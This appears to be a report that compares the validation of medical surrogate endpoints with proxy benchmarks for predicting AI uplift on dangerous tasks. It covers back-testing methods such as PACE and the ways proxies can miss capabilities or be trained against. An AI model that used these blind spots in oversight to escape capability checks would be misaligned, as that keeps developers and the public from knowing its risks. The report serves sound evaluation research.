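In *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) observe that individual-level estimates are often large while trial-level estimates often fall short of the thresholds researchers set. They tested the reliability of both by simulating sets of 10, 20 and 30 trials, each with several hundred patients or more, for a yes-or-no surrogate. The trial-level R² estimates averaged about 0.70 when the true value was 0.95, and about 0.39 when it was 0.30. The individual-level estimates were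 several times too high. An analyst could therefore easily mistake an excellent surrogate for a mediocre one, and an individual-level association is likely to look stronger than it is.

There is no agreed threshold for validating a surrogate. The FDA has published no official cut-offs, so one research team had to choose its own for a blood cancer surrogate, the near-absence of cancer cells after treatment. Ge and colleagues report that the team would count the surrogate as fully validated only if at least one of two estimates of R²_trial exceeded 0.8 and neither fell below 0.7, with further conditions on the confidence limits and the individual-level association. Germany's health technology agency is stricter about uncertainty and, according to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, wants the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation to be above 0.85.

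### The surrogate threshold effect

A high R² doesn't show how much a drug must improve the surrogate before anyone can conclude that it improves the true endpoint. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a measure of this in *Surrogate threshold effect*. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint, after allowing for the uncertainty of the prediction.

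Finding it takes a regression line and its prediction limits. For a new trial with surrogate effect α₀, the simpler model of Buyse and colleagues predicts a true effect with

mean = β + (d_ab / d_aa)(α₀ − α)

variance = d_bb − d_ab² / d_aa,

where α and β are now the averages across past trials. In practice, the analyst also adds the uncertainty in the estimates of these quantities. The threshold is the value of α₀ at which the 95% prediction limit just touches zero.

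*Recurrence-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival after neoadjuvant chemotherapy* gives a worked case from oesophageal cancer. The analysis uses hazard ratios (HR), which compare the rate of an event in two treatment groups, so that 0.8 means a 20% lower rate. The fitted line was

ln(HR for death) = 0.868 × ln(HR for recurrence or death) + 0.070,

and the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.703. Suppose a new treatment achieves a ratio of 0.8 on the surrogate. The line predicts a ratio of 0.88 for death, which looks like a benefit, but 0.8 misses the threshold and the true effect could well be nil. At the threshold itself, the predicted ratio for death is 0.79. The same analysis estimated R² at 100%, with a confidence interval from 40% to 100%. Someone who saw only the headline R² would have thought the surrogate perfect, while the threshold shows that only a fairly large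 effect on it is informative.

The measure is good but underused. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* found it in only four of the studies reviewed, and none of those studies had tested its own regression equation on outside data. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 cancer drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Only two of the 37 surrogates in those appraisals came with a numerical relationship to the final outcome.

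### The FDA's three classes

The FDA sorts surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them:

- A **candidate** surrogate is still under evaluation.
- A **reasonably likely** surrogate has a strong rationale in biology or population data, but too little trial evidence to count as validated. It can support accelerated approval, which gives patients with serious diseases earlier access to a drug while further data show whether the benefit is real.
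- A **validated** surrogate has a clear biological mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a particular benefit. It can support traditional approval with no further trial of the benefit itself.

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group says that a correlation between the surrogate and the clinical outcome across individuals is necessary but not sufficient for validation, which usually takes several randomised trials. It allows exceptions when the surrogate lies directly in the path of the disease or is the disease itself. For example, doctors regard the lasting disappearance of the hepatitis C virus as a cure, and the evidence for that surrogate came from observational studies.

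A surrogate's place in one of these classes applies only to a particular use, and it can be lost. In its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA lists each surrogate with a disease, a patient population and usually a mechanism of action, and warns against assuming that it will work in another setting. If later trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for accelerated approval. The table also includes a case where a cheap test extends the result of an expensive one to a related group. A company can use bone density to show that an osteoporosis drug works in men, but only after the drug has prevented fractures in postmenopausal women.

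### What corresponds to a surrogate in an AI evaluation

A benchmark score used to predict a model's real-world danger has more in common with a laboratory assay of a drug, such as a test of how strongly the drug binds to its target in a dish, than with S used to predict T. S is something that happens to a patient after treatment, in both groups of a trial, while the score is a property of the model that exists before anyone has used it.

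| Drug trial | Uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Drug | AI model |
| Laboratory assay of the drug | Benchmark score |
| Patient | Participant |
| Surrogate endpoint | Intermediate milestone that a participant reaches |
| True endpoint | Completion of the whole task |
| Treatment effect | Uplift |

Prentice's capture condition is uninformative when applied to a model's benchmark score. Suppose an analyst assigns the model's score of 40 to every participant who used the model and zero to everyone else. The score then only identifies a participant's group, so knowing the group adds no further information about the outcome, and the capture condition holds automatically. It would also hold if the score came from a spelling test. The individual-level association is meaningless too, because everyone in a group has the same score.

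An intermediate milestone, such as finishing an early stage of a laboratory workflow, does not have this problem. Each participant, with or without the model, either reaches it or doesn't, so all the methods above apply. However, a milestone saves less than a benchmark. It could shorten a trial from eight weeks to perhaps two or three, but the developer would still need to recruit and randomise participants and give them a laboratory.

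The surrogate paradox can also occur with milestones. A model might help people through the first stage with a shortcut that makes the last one harder. With the numbers from the drug example, the share of people who reach the milestone would rise from 50% to 80%, but the share who complete the task would fall from 50% to 40%. A developer who looked only at the milestone would get a false alarm.

The reverse case, with the two groups' results swapped, is more dangerous. Without the model, 80% of people reach the milestone and 40% complete the task. With the model, 50% reach the milestone and 50% complete the task. This could happen if the model showed people a route that skipped the milestone. The model would look like a hindrance on the milestone measure, although it raised the completion rate by 10 points. This miss comes from the same failure of the capture condition.

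Drug regulators mostly worry about the first kind of error, in which the surrogate indicates an effect that does not exist. The burden of proof protects them against the second kind, since a drug with no visible effect on the surrogate isn't approved on that basis. AI developers are in the opposite position, because a model with no visible effect on the proxy gets released. A developer who borrows the medical criteria therefore has to reverse some of them, most clearly the surrogate threshold effect. For ruling out a dangerous capability, the useful threshold is the highest proxy score at which the upper prediction limit for uplift stays below the level the developer will tolerate.

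Suppose a developer tolerates a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a task. Past trials predict a rise of 2 points for a model that scores 20 on the benchmark and 10 points for one that scores 40, give or take 8 points in each case. The best estimate reaches the limit at a score of 40, but the developer can rule out a rise above the limit only for models that score 20 or less.

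### How many trials a benchmark would need

Although a benchmark score cannot be a surrogate endpoint, it could still predict uplift. The evidence would have the same form as the trial-level analysis, with the score in place of the effect on the surrogate:

uplift of model i = a + b × (score of model i) + error.

Each data point pairs one model's score with that model's measured effect on people in a trial. Correlations between scores can't replace these data, because newer and larger models tend to do better on most tests. Two benchmarks can therefore rank twenty models almost identically even if neither predicts what a novice can do with any of them. Similarly, in drug development, agreement between two laboratory assays doesn't show that either predicts a drug's effect on patients.

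The German agency's rule requires the lower confidence limit of the correlation to exceed 0.85, which can take many pairs to show. Under the standard approximation for correlations, about 15 pairs would be enough if the observed correlation were 0.95, and about 86 if it were 0.90. If every pair required its own trial at $1.9 million, the price of the Active Site trial, the total cost would be about $29 million in the first case and $163 million in the second. With only four pairs, an observed correlation of 0.90 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.45 to nearly 1. These figures are optimistic because they ignore the error in each trial's estimate of uplift, which tends to weaken the observed correlation.

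Almost no such pairs of proxy score and measured effect exist. Even the Active Site trial measured one effect for a set of models, not one for each. Testing several models, including old and weak ones, in one trial with a single control group would be a cheaper way to collect pairs, since most of a trial's costs are fixed. The pairs would not be fully independent, because an unusually good or bad control group would shift every model's uplift. They would still show whether higher scores go with larger effects.

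By the FDA's standards, no benchmark is a validated proxy for uplift in the laboratory. VCT could arguably be classed as "reasonably likely" to predict uplift, since a novice would plausibly need help with troubleshooting, and most other benchmarks are only candidates. A developer could use a proxy of this quality in the way accelerated approval does, by releasing the model with safeguards, committing to a trial, and changing the safeguards if the trial's results contradict the proxy's. This doesn't work for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't change the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded.

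### A checklist for an AI proxy

Someone who wants to rely on a proxy evaluation can put the medical criteria to it as follows.

1. **State what the proxy is for.** Name the kind of model, the kind of user and the outcome. Evidence about novices who use a chatbot does not carry over to experts, or to an agent that works by itself.
2. **Explain the mechanism.** Say why a model could not provide dangerous help without doing well on the proxy, and list the routes by which it might.
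3. **Identify the type of proxy.** A participant's milestone can be a surrogate endpoint in the medical sense. A model's benchmark score cannot, and needs evidence from many models.
4. **For a milestone, test the capture condition.** Among participants who reached the milestone, compare the completion rates of those with and without the model, then do the same for participants who did not reach it. A clear difference counts against the milestone, but the absence of one in a small trial proves little.
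5. **For a benchmark, count the pairs.** Ask how many models have both a score and a measured uplift. With fewer than about ten, any correlation is too uncertain to support a rule-out.
6. **Look at the range of models.** If all the pairs come from chatbots of one generation, they say little about a model that works in a new way.
7. **Ask for a prediction with its limits.** For a rule-out, the upper limit of the predicted uplift has to be below the tolerable level. An R² alone is not enough.
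8. **Check the prediction on new models.** The models that the analyst used to fit the relationship cannot also confirm it.
9. **Say in advance what would disqualify the proxy.** If a later trial finds uplift that the proxy did not predict, stop using it for rule-outs until someone has explained why.

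## How surrogate endpoints have failed and succeeded in medicine

In 1996, the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets classified the ways a surrogate endpoint can mislead. The surrogate may lie outside the chain of events through which the disease causes harm, or on only one of several such chains. The treatment may work through a pathway that bypasses the surrogate, or it may have effects unrelated to the disease that the surrogate does not capture. All of these have happened with treatments that doctors had good reasons to believe in. Researchers are still tempted to use surrogates because outcome trials are so expensive. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming call this expense a powerful incentive to look for smaller and shorter designs.

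### Side effects that the surrogate misses

In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra heartbeats that predict sudden death after a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing in 1987 whether this saved lives.

The trial's design favoured the surrogate. According to the registry entry in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors at 27 centres first gave the drugs openly and then randomised only the patients who responded. Hardly anyone expected the drugs to cause harm. DeMets notes in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that the formal stopping boundary was for benefit, while the boundary for harm was only advisory.

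In April 1989, the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. By the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. In a follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

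The investigators could not say why the drugs killed people. A common explanation is that the drugs provoke lethal rhythms in damaged hearts while suppressing the extra beats. Non-fatal events, such as fainting and new heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a cheaper trial that counted those would have missed the harm too. The equivalent in an AI test would be a model that helps people with the measured step but also gives advice on an unmeasured step that changes whether they finish.

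*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's result too broadly, extending it from patients who had recently had a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. If that is right, a surrogate's failure in one setting, like its success, does not necessarily carry over to another.

Sodium fluoride, an osteoporosis treatment, is a similar case. DeMets describes a trial of 202 postmenopausal women in which fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35%, but the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. The new bone was apparently more fragile. This is a good reason for the FDA to insist on fracture data in women before it accepts bone density as evidence in men.

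### Surrogates off the causal path

People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed torcetrapib, which raises HDL by blocking a protein called CETP. The outcome trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk. All of them took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by 25%.

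The torcetrapib trial was supposed to last about four and a half years, but Pfizer ended it after a median follow-up of 550 days. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of those not on it, and that 1.2% died, compared with 0.8%. The hazard ratio for death was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

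Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points, but this doesn't seem to explain the harm. Patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 points had a lower death rate (0.9%) than the rest (1.5%). The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) think the harm was probably specific to torcetrapib and not shared by other CETP blockers.

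Side effects may explain the harm, but they don't explain the missing benefit well. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review, reasons that if HDL protects the heart as people had believed, the drug should have cut deaths by 25% through its effect on LDL and by 75% through its effect on HDL. Side effects would have had to cancel both reductions and then add the 25% increase that the review takes as the observed harm. The review adds these percentages to get 125%, but relative risks multiply, so the side effects would have had to make death almost seven times as likely (1.25 / (0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 6.7). It is easier to believe that the drug's effect on HDL never produced the 75% reduction. Another CETP blocker, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure and still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths.

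HDL is therefore probably more a sign of good heart health than a cause of it, and torcetrapib also had harmful side effects. An AI benchmark would likewise measure a sign of uplift rather than a cause if its scores tracked uplift only because larger models do better at everything. Training a model to score lower would then leave it just as useful to an attacker.

Artery wall thickness is closer to the disease than HDL is, and it was a better guide to torcetrapib's effects. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a two-year trial in which researchers scanned the neck arteries of 900 patients. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 52%, but the artery walls were no thinner than on placebo, and one secondary measure was slightly worse.

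Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, used stored blood from the ILLUMINATE trial to calculate a risk score from nine proteins, with a formula developed earlier on other patients. After three months, the predicted risk had risen by 1.08 percentage points more with torcetrapib than without it. The actual increase in cardiovascular events was 1.2 points. This close match suggests that a broad set of measurements can detect side effects that a single chosen marker misses. However, the study covered only one drug, whose harm was already known, and several of the researchers worked for Pfizer or for the company whose assay they used. The study also doesn't show how often the score would wrongly flag a safe drug.

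Genetic evidence is supposed to prevent mistakes like the one made with HDL. Such evidence had long pointed to lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle, as a cause of heart disease, according to Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. The first outcome trial of a drug targeting the particle enrolled 8,323 patients with heart disease and high lipoprotein(a) levels. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), published in November, reports that the drug, pelacarsen, lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% but did not change the time before a major cardiovascular event.

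It is too early to say why, but one possibility is timing. Brody and colleagues point out that genetic studies estimate the effect of a lifelong difference, which may not match the effect of a change late in life. Lipoprotein(a) could therefore cause heart disease and still be a bad surrogate in patients who already have the disease.

### One causal path among several

The dispute over Alzheimer's drugs is about how well a surrogate on the causal path predicts clinical benefit. The surrogate is amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen ran two nearly identical trials of aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, and stopped both in 2019 because success looked unlikely. A later analysis found that amyloid had fallen in both trials, but patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on placebo in only one, by 22%.

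None of the FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the positive trial of aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, judging that reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow decline. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

Lecanemab, a similar antibody, did better in a trial of 1,795 people with early disease. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, 27% less than the 1.66 points for those on placebo. The FDA converted the drug's accelerated approval to a traditional one in July 2023. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 1.7% of those on placebo. Donanemab, a third antibody, also slowed decline. Gantenerumab lowered amyloid in two large trials but did not slow decline significantly.

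Supporters of these drugs say the pattern makes sense, because the antibodies that clear most of the amyloid are the ones that help. Sceptics reply that a difference of 0.45 points is too small for most families to notice, and that some patients may have worked out from brain swelling which treatment they were getting. Both can be right, because amyloid is probably only one of several causes of damage, along with the protein tau and inflammation. If so, removing nearly all of it would help a little, and removing only some might not help at all. Similarly, an AI model could give excellent help with the troubleshooting a benchmark measures but make little difference to most novices, because they fail for other reasons, such as poor manual technique.

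### Benefits that bypass the surrogate

For someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability, the most instructive case is a drug that worked even though the surrogate endpoint did not change. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their white blood cells cannot make the chemicals that kill bacteria. Researchers expected interferon gamma to restore production of these chemicals and considered a short trial that would measure only that. They instead followed 128 patients and counted infections. The drug reduced infections, although production of the chemicals did not change.

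Patients on interferon had 20 serious infections, compared with 56 among those on placebo, even though their production of bacteria-killing chemicals had not changed measurably. Anyone who had run a short trial measuring only those chemicals would have concluded that the drug did nothing. The equivalent in AI testing would be a model that scores badly on recalled knowledge but makes novices more successful by finding and explaining the right papers.

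A surrogate can also be misleading if researchers measure it too early. DeMets describes a trial in which 1,441 people with diabetes received either tight or ordinary blood sugar control. Early on, small defects in the blood vessels of the eye tended to be worse under tight control. With longer follow-up, the patients under tight control had clearly less visual impairment and needed less laser surgery.

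Even a trial that measures the true endpoint can be badly wrong. In one trial of the heart failure drug vesnarinone, a 60 mg dose had no effect on symptoms or on how much patients could exercise, but 13 of 239 patients on it died, compared with 33 of 238 on placebo (p = 0.002). This looked like another benefit that the surrogates had missed. A later trial with 3,833 patients found that the same dose increased deaths. Anyone who checks a cheap test against a single expensive trial therefore risks checking it against a wrong result.

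### Surrogates that earned trust

HIV researchers first relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, but these counts were a mediocre guide to treatment. In one trial of 467 patients, which DeMets also cites, the drug ddI improved CD4 counts more than the drug ddC after two months, but 100 patients died on ddI, compared with 88 on ddC.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, turned out to be a much better surrogate endpoint. HIV drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, so viral load measures something close to their whole intended effect. In 1997, a group of company, academic and government scientists pooled trials with more than 5,000 patients and found that larger and longer reductions in viral load went with less progression to AIDS or death. The FDA then accepted viral load for traditional approval, so companies no longer had to wait for patients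 to fall ill.

Blood pressure is the surrogate endpoint with the most evidence behind it. In 2016, Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with over 600,000 participants and found that each 10 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the risk of stroke by 27% and of death by 13%. The trials covered drugs that lower blood pressure in several unrelated ways, so the benefit probably did not come from a side effect of one class. In a large American trial, however, patients on doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older diuretic, and the difference in their blood pressure was too small to explain the gap. DeMets warns that success for one drug does not guarantee success for the next, even in the same class.

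A more recent success is minimal residual disease in myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Minimal residual disease means the few cancer cells that sensitive tests can still find after treatment. Modern drugs keep many patients free of progression for years, so trials that wait for progression have become very slow. Two research groups pooled patient-level data from randomised trials, and in April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 that the absence of detectable cells could support accelerated approval. The association with later outcomes was strong for individual patients but weaker for differences between treatments. This evidence is good enough for accelerated approval, which depends on further follow-up, but it is weaker than the evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate.

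In all three cases, researchers had a convincing mechanism and data from many randomised trials. For HIV and blood pressure, the trials also covered treatments that worked in different ways. An AI proxy would need the same kind of evidence, with fresh checks as models change.

### Accelerated approval and the confirmatory trial

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. A company that uses it to reach the market early must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the approval becomes permanent. Otherwise, the FDA can withdraw it.

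Bevacizumab is a cancer drug that cuts off a tumour's blood supply. In a trial of 722 women with advanced breast cancer, adding it to chemotherapy doubled the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2008, although its advisers had narrowly voted against approval.

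In two further trials, the gain in time before progression shrank to about one to three months, depending on the chemotherapy, and again there was no proven gain in survival. The drug also caused high blood pressure, bleeding and, occasionally, holes in the bowel. In November 2011, the FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer, but the drug stayed on the market for other cancers. European regulators reviewed much the same evidence and kept the approval for one breast cancer combination. The surrogate had failed to predict survival, but the first trial had also exaggerated the drug's effect on the surrogate, which only repeating the measurement could reveal.

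Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published the best recent figures in 2024. They followed 46 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years:

| Result | Number of uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial | 20 | 43% |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
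| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

The first row overlaps with the others. More uses received permanent approval than had shown a benefit patients would feel, because the FDA often accepts another surrogate, usually progression-free survival, as confirmation. A drug that hasn't shown a benefit may still work, since some trials are too small or end too early to detect one. Still, when fewer than half of the approved uses have shown a benefit after five years, the system needs a reliable way to withdraw approval for those that don't work.

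The weak point of accelerated approval has been delay in confirming that drugs work and withdrawing those that don't. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but it stayed on the market until 2023. In December 2022, Congress responded to such delays by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Companies must now report on progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

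In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA explained that a trial is generally "under way" if it has a realistic completion date and the company has begun enrolling patients. The timing matters because patients have little reason to accept a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor. In August 2025, the FDA also proposed that randomised cancer trials should examine overall survival for signs of harm, even when researchers use another endpoint to judge whether the drug works. This is a sensible response to cases like CAST because it lets researchers use the surrogate to look for benefit while still counting deaths.

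An AI developer could copy the 2022 rule by recruiting participants for an uplift trial before releasing a model. Otherwise the developer can easily postpone the trial, and few people will still be using the model when the results arrive.

### Where the medical analogy breaks down

Drug trials usually limit the damage from a bad surrogate. ILLUMINATE's summary lists 34 more cardiovascular and other deaths with torcetrapib than without it, but an independent board was comparing deaths against a control group and recommended stopping the trial. The people harmed had also agreed to take part. If someone used an AI model to cause an epidemic, most victims would never have used the model, and the epidemic itself might be the first clear evidence that the proxy was wrong. Patients have less protection outside trials. Doctors were already prescribing encainide and flecainide when CAST began, and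 they had no control group that could reveal the deaths among their patients.

The FDA took almost four years to reverse its decision on bevacizumab, but a company that runs a model on its own servers could restrict access within hours. Withdrawal might therefore be a better safeguard for hosted models than it is for drugs. Developers can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so for those models the confirmatory trial would have to come before release, and approval would no longer be accelerated.

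A drug also stays the same molecule after approval, whereas a model's abilities can grow after release as users find better prompts, connect new tools or fine-tune it. A trial that found little uplift may therefore be out of date within months. Unlike a tumour, an attacker will deliberately look for weak points, such as uses that testers overlooked.

Sample size is a less obvious problem. Researchers need about 9,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 0.8% to 1.2%, roughly the difference in ILLUMINATE. The Active Site trial had 153 people in total. If only a small share of attackers could succeed even with a model's help, an uplift trial of any affordable size would miss a 50% increase in that share. Researchers can only look for larger effects on easier stand-in tasks, so the target evaluation itself relies on surrogates and has the same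 problem.

AI developers that keep their old models can check a new proxy against past trials more easily than drug researchers can. Williams and colleagues could test their protein score on torcetrapib only because Pfizer had frozen patients' blood, and they had enough blood to test 472 patients at two points in time. A developer can run any new benchmark on its old models as often as it likes and compare the scores with trial results from years before.

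## Testing a proxy on models whose expensive results are already known

Back-testing compares a new proxy's scores on old models with those models' known expensive results. It costs little more than running the proxy, but there are too few uplift trials to back-test a proxy for uplift properly. The best evidence on how well proxies do in back-tests comes from cheaper targets, such as benchmarks where AI agents fix software bugs, because researchers have results on those for a dozen models or more.

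### How to run a back-test

1. **Collect models that have both scores.** The two scores should come from the same version of each model, with comparable elicitation. Some of the models should be above the target score that would count as dangerous, and some below it.
2. **Hold some models out.** Do this before choosing the proxy's questions, because choosing questions is part of the fitting.
3. **Fit the relation on the remaining models.** In the simplest case this is a straight line: predicted target score = a + b × proxy score.
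4. **Predict the held-out models' target scores and compare them with the real ones.**
5. **Repeat the exercise with simpler predictors.** Two useful ones are the average target score of the fitted models and a general index of model ability. A proxy that can't beat both adds nothing.

The comparison should produce four results:

- **Mean error:** the average distance between the predicted and actual target scores, in points.
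- **Rank agreement:** either the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the real one, or the share of pairs in the right order, which is 50% for guessing.
- **Miss rate:** among models at or above the dangerous target score, the share that the proxy fails to flag.
- **False alarm rate:** among models below that score, the share that the proxy flags.

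The last two matter because the average error can be small even when one prediction is badly wrong. If the predictions are off by 1 point for nine models and by 21 points for the strongest, the mean error is only 3 points.

The choice of models to hold out matters at least as much as the formula. Many researchers use leave-one-out testing, in which they predict each model's result from those of all the others. This makes good use of scarce data, but most of the predictions draw on models that are stronger or newer than the one being predicted. A developer can't count on that with a new frontier model, which may be better than every model with a known result. To imitate that situation, the tester has to hold out the newest and strongest models together. Removing only the strongest leaves the runner-up in the sample, and the two are probably close in capability.

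### PACE, a favourable case

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used models' answers to ordinary test questions to try to predict how well the models do as agents, working with tools over many steps. They had scores for 14 models on 19 cheap benchmarks and four agent benchmarks (GAIA and three tests of software engineering).

The cheap benchmarks supplied 44,238 candidate questions, from which PACE picks 100 for each target. It works as follows:

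1. For each question, PACE calculates the rank correlation between the models' scores on that question and their scores on the target. The size of the correlation, ignoring its sign, is the question's relevance.
2. PACE also calculates each question's leverage, which is how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the full table of models and questions. It finds these patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarise a large table with a few underlying factors.
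3. Some of the 100 places go to the questions with the highest relevance, and the rest go to those with the highest relevance multiplied by leverage.
4. A linear regression on each group of questions predicts the target score, and PACE takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

The target scores are noisy because each agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks. PACE accounts for this noise by redrawing the tasks at random many times and fitting the regression to all the resulting averages. Without this step, the average rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66. An uplift trial with few participants is probably an even noisier target, so anyone who back-tests a proxy against one should account for the noise in a similar way.

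The leave-one-out results were:

| Target | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The proxy costs less than 1% as much as the agent benchmarks. At the prices Song and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, and the 100 proxy questions cost a dollar or two.

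PACE's predictions have the smallest error on SWE-bench Verified but rank the models least accurately there, presumably because the 14 models score close together. A mean error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the models' scores differ. One rough comparison is a regression that Song and colleagues penalised so heavily that its predictions had no rank correlation with the real scores. Its mean error was 7.5 points, roughly twice PACE's.

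Each time they held out a model, Song and colleagues chose PACE's questions again without using that model's results. This matters because, with 13 models to fit on and 44,238 questions to choose from, about 44 questions would have a correlation with the target stronger than 0.8 even if every question were pure noise. Their results for Lasso, a regression method that selects and weights questions in one step, show the danger of judging a proxy on the models used to fit it. Lasso's mean error was 0.5 points on those models and 5.7 points on held-out models, compared with 2.9 and 3.8 for PACE.

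### What 14 models cannot show

Song and colleagues give no error bars for these results. A correlation of 0.81 across 14 models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.94 by the standard approximation. The interval for SWE-bench Verified is about 0.2 to 0.89, and a proxy with a correlation at the low end of that range would be nearly useless.

Small sets of models can also produce spurious correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents and found a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

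Misses are even harder to measure, because only a few of 14 models are likely to score above any danger threshold. PACE has no such threshold, so Song and colleagues report no miss rate.

The leave-one-out design also gives little evidence of how well PACE would predict the next frontier model. When PACE predicts Claude Opus 4.6, its regression has already been fitted to Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The main limitation Song and colleagues name is that the error may grow when a new model is unlike the ones used for fitting, so they recommend refreshing that set regularly. They also warn that developers could train models on the 100 questions once those are public, and that all their agent results came from a single software framework.

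Some of the proxies also work for reasons that are hard to explain. Of the 100 questions that predict SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in text-only code, 63 come from benchmarks of visual puzzles and web page images. Song and colleagues think these questions separate frontier models most sharply, while most of the models already handle ordinary coding questions. If they are right, the proxy measures something that correlates with bug fixing among these 14 models. It would predict too high a score for a new model with better vision but no better coding.

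Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to compare candidate models, to track a model's progress during training, and to decide which models should get the full agent test. The first two uses seem safe enough. But for a dangerous capability, the third would mean skipping the full test whenever the proxy score was low, and the back-test provides no evidence that this would be safe.

### Predicting models stronger than any in the sample

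More research has examined whether a small part of a benchmark can predict a model's score on the whole benchmark. This should be easier than PACE's task, because the questions used for prediction come from the target benchmark itself. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The methods could use every older model's answer to every question, but only 50 answers from each new model.

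They split the models in two ways. In one, they chose the new models at random, so the sample included models similar to the new ones. In the other, they fitted each method to the weakest half of the models and tested it on the top 30%. The table shows the mean error in points for four of the methods.

| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
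| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Regression with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regressions beat the plain average for similar models but were about three times worse for stronger ones. Using 200 questions instead of 50 hardly helped the regression, whose error for stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. This is probably because the regression learns which questions separate weak models from each other, and strong models get most of those right. Penalised regressions also pull predictions towards the average of the models they were fitted on, so they probably underestimate stronger models, which in a test for dangerous capabilities would mean missing capabilities the models have.

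The exception, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), predicts the new model's result on every question and then corrects the total using the 50 real answers. Even for stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only by about 13% on average.

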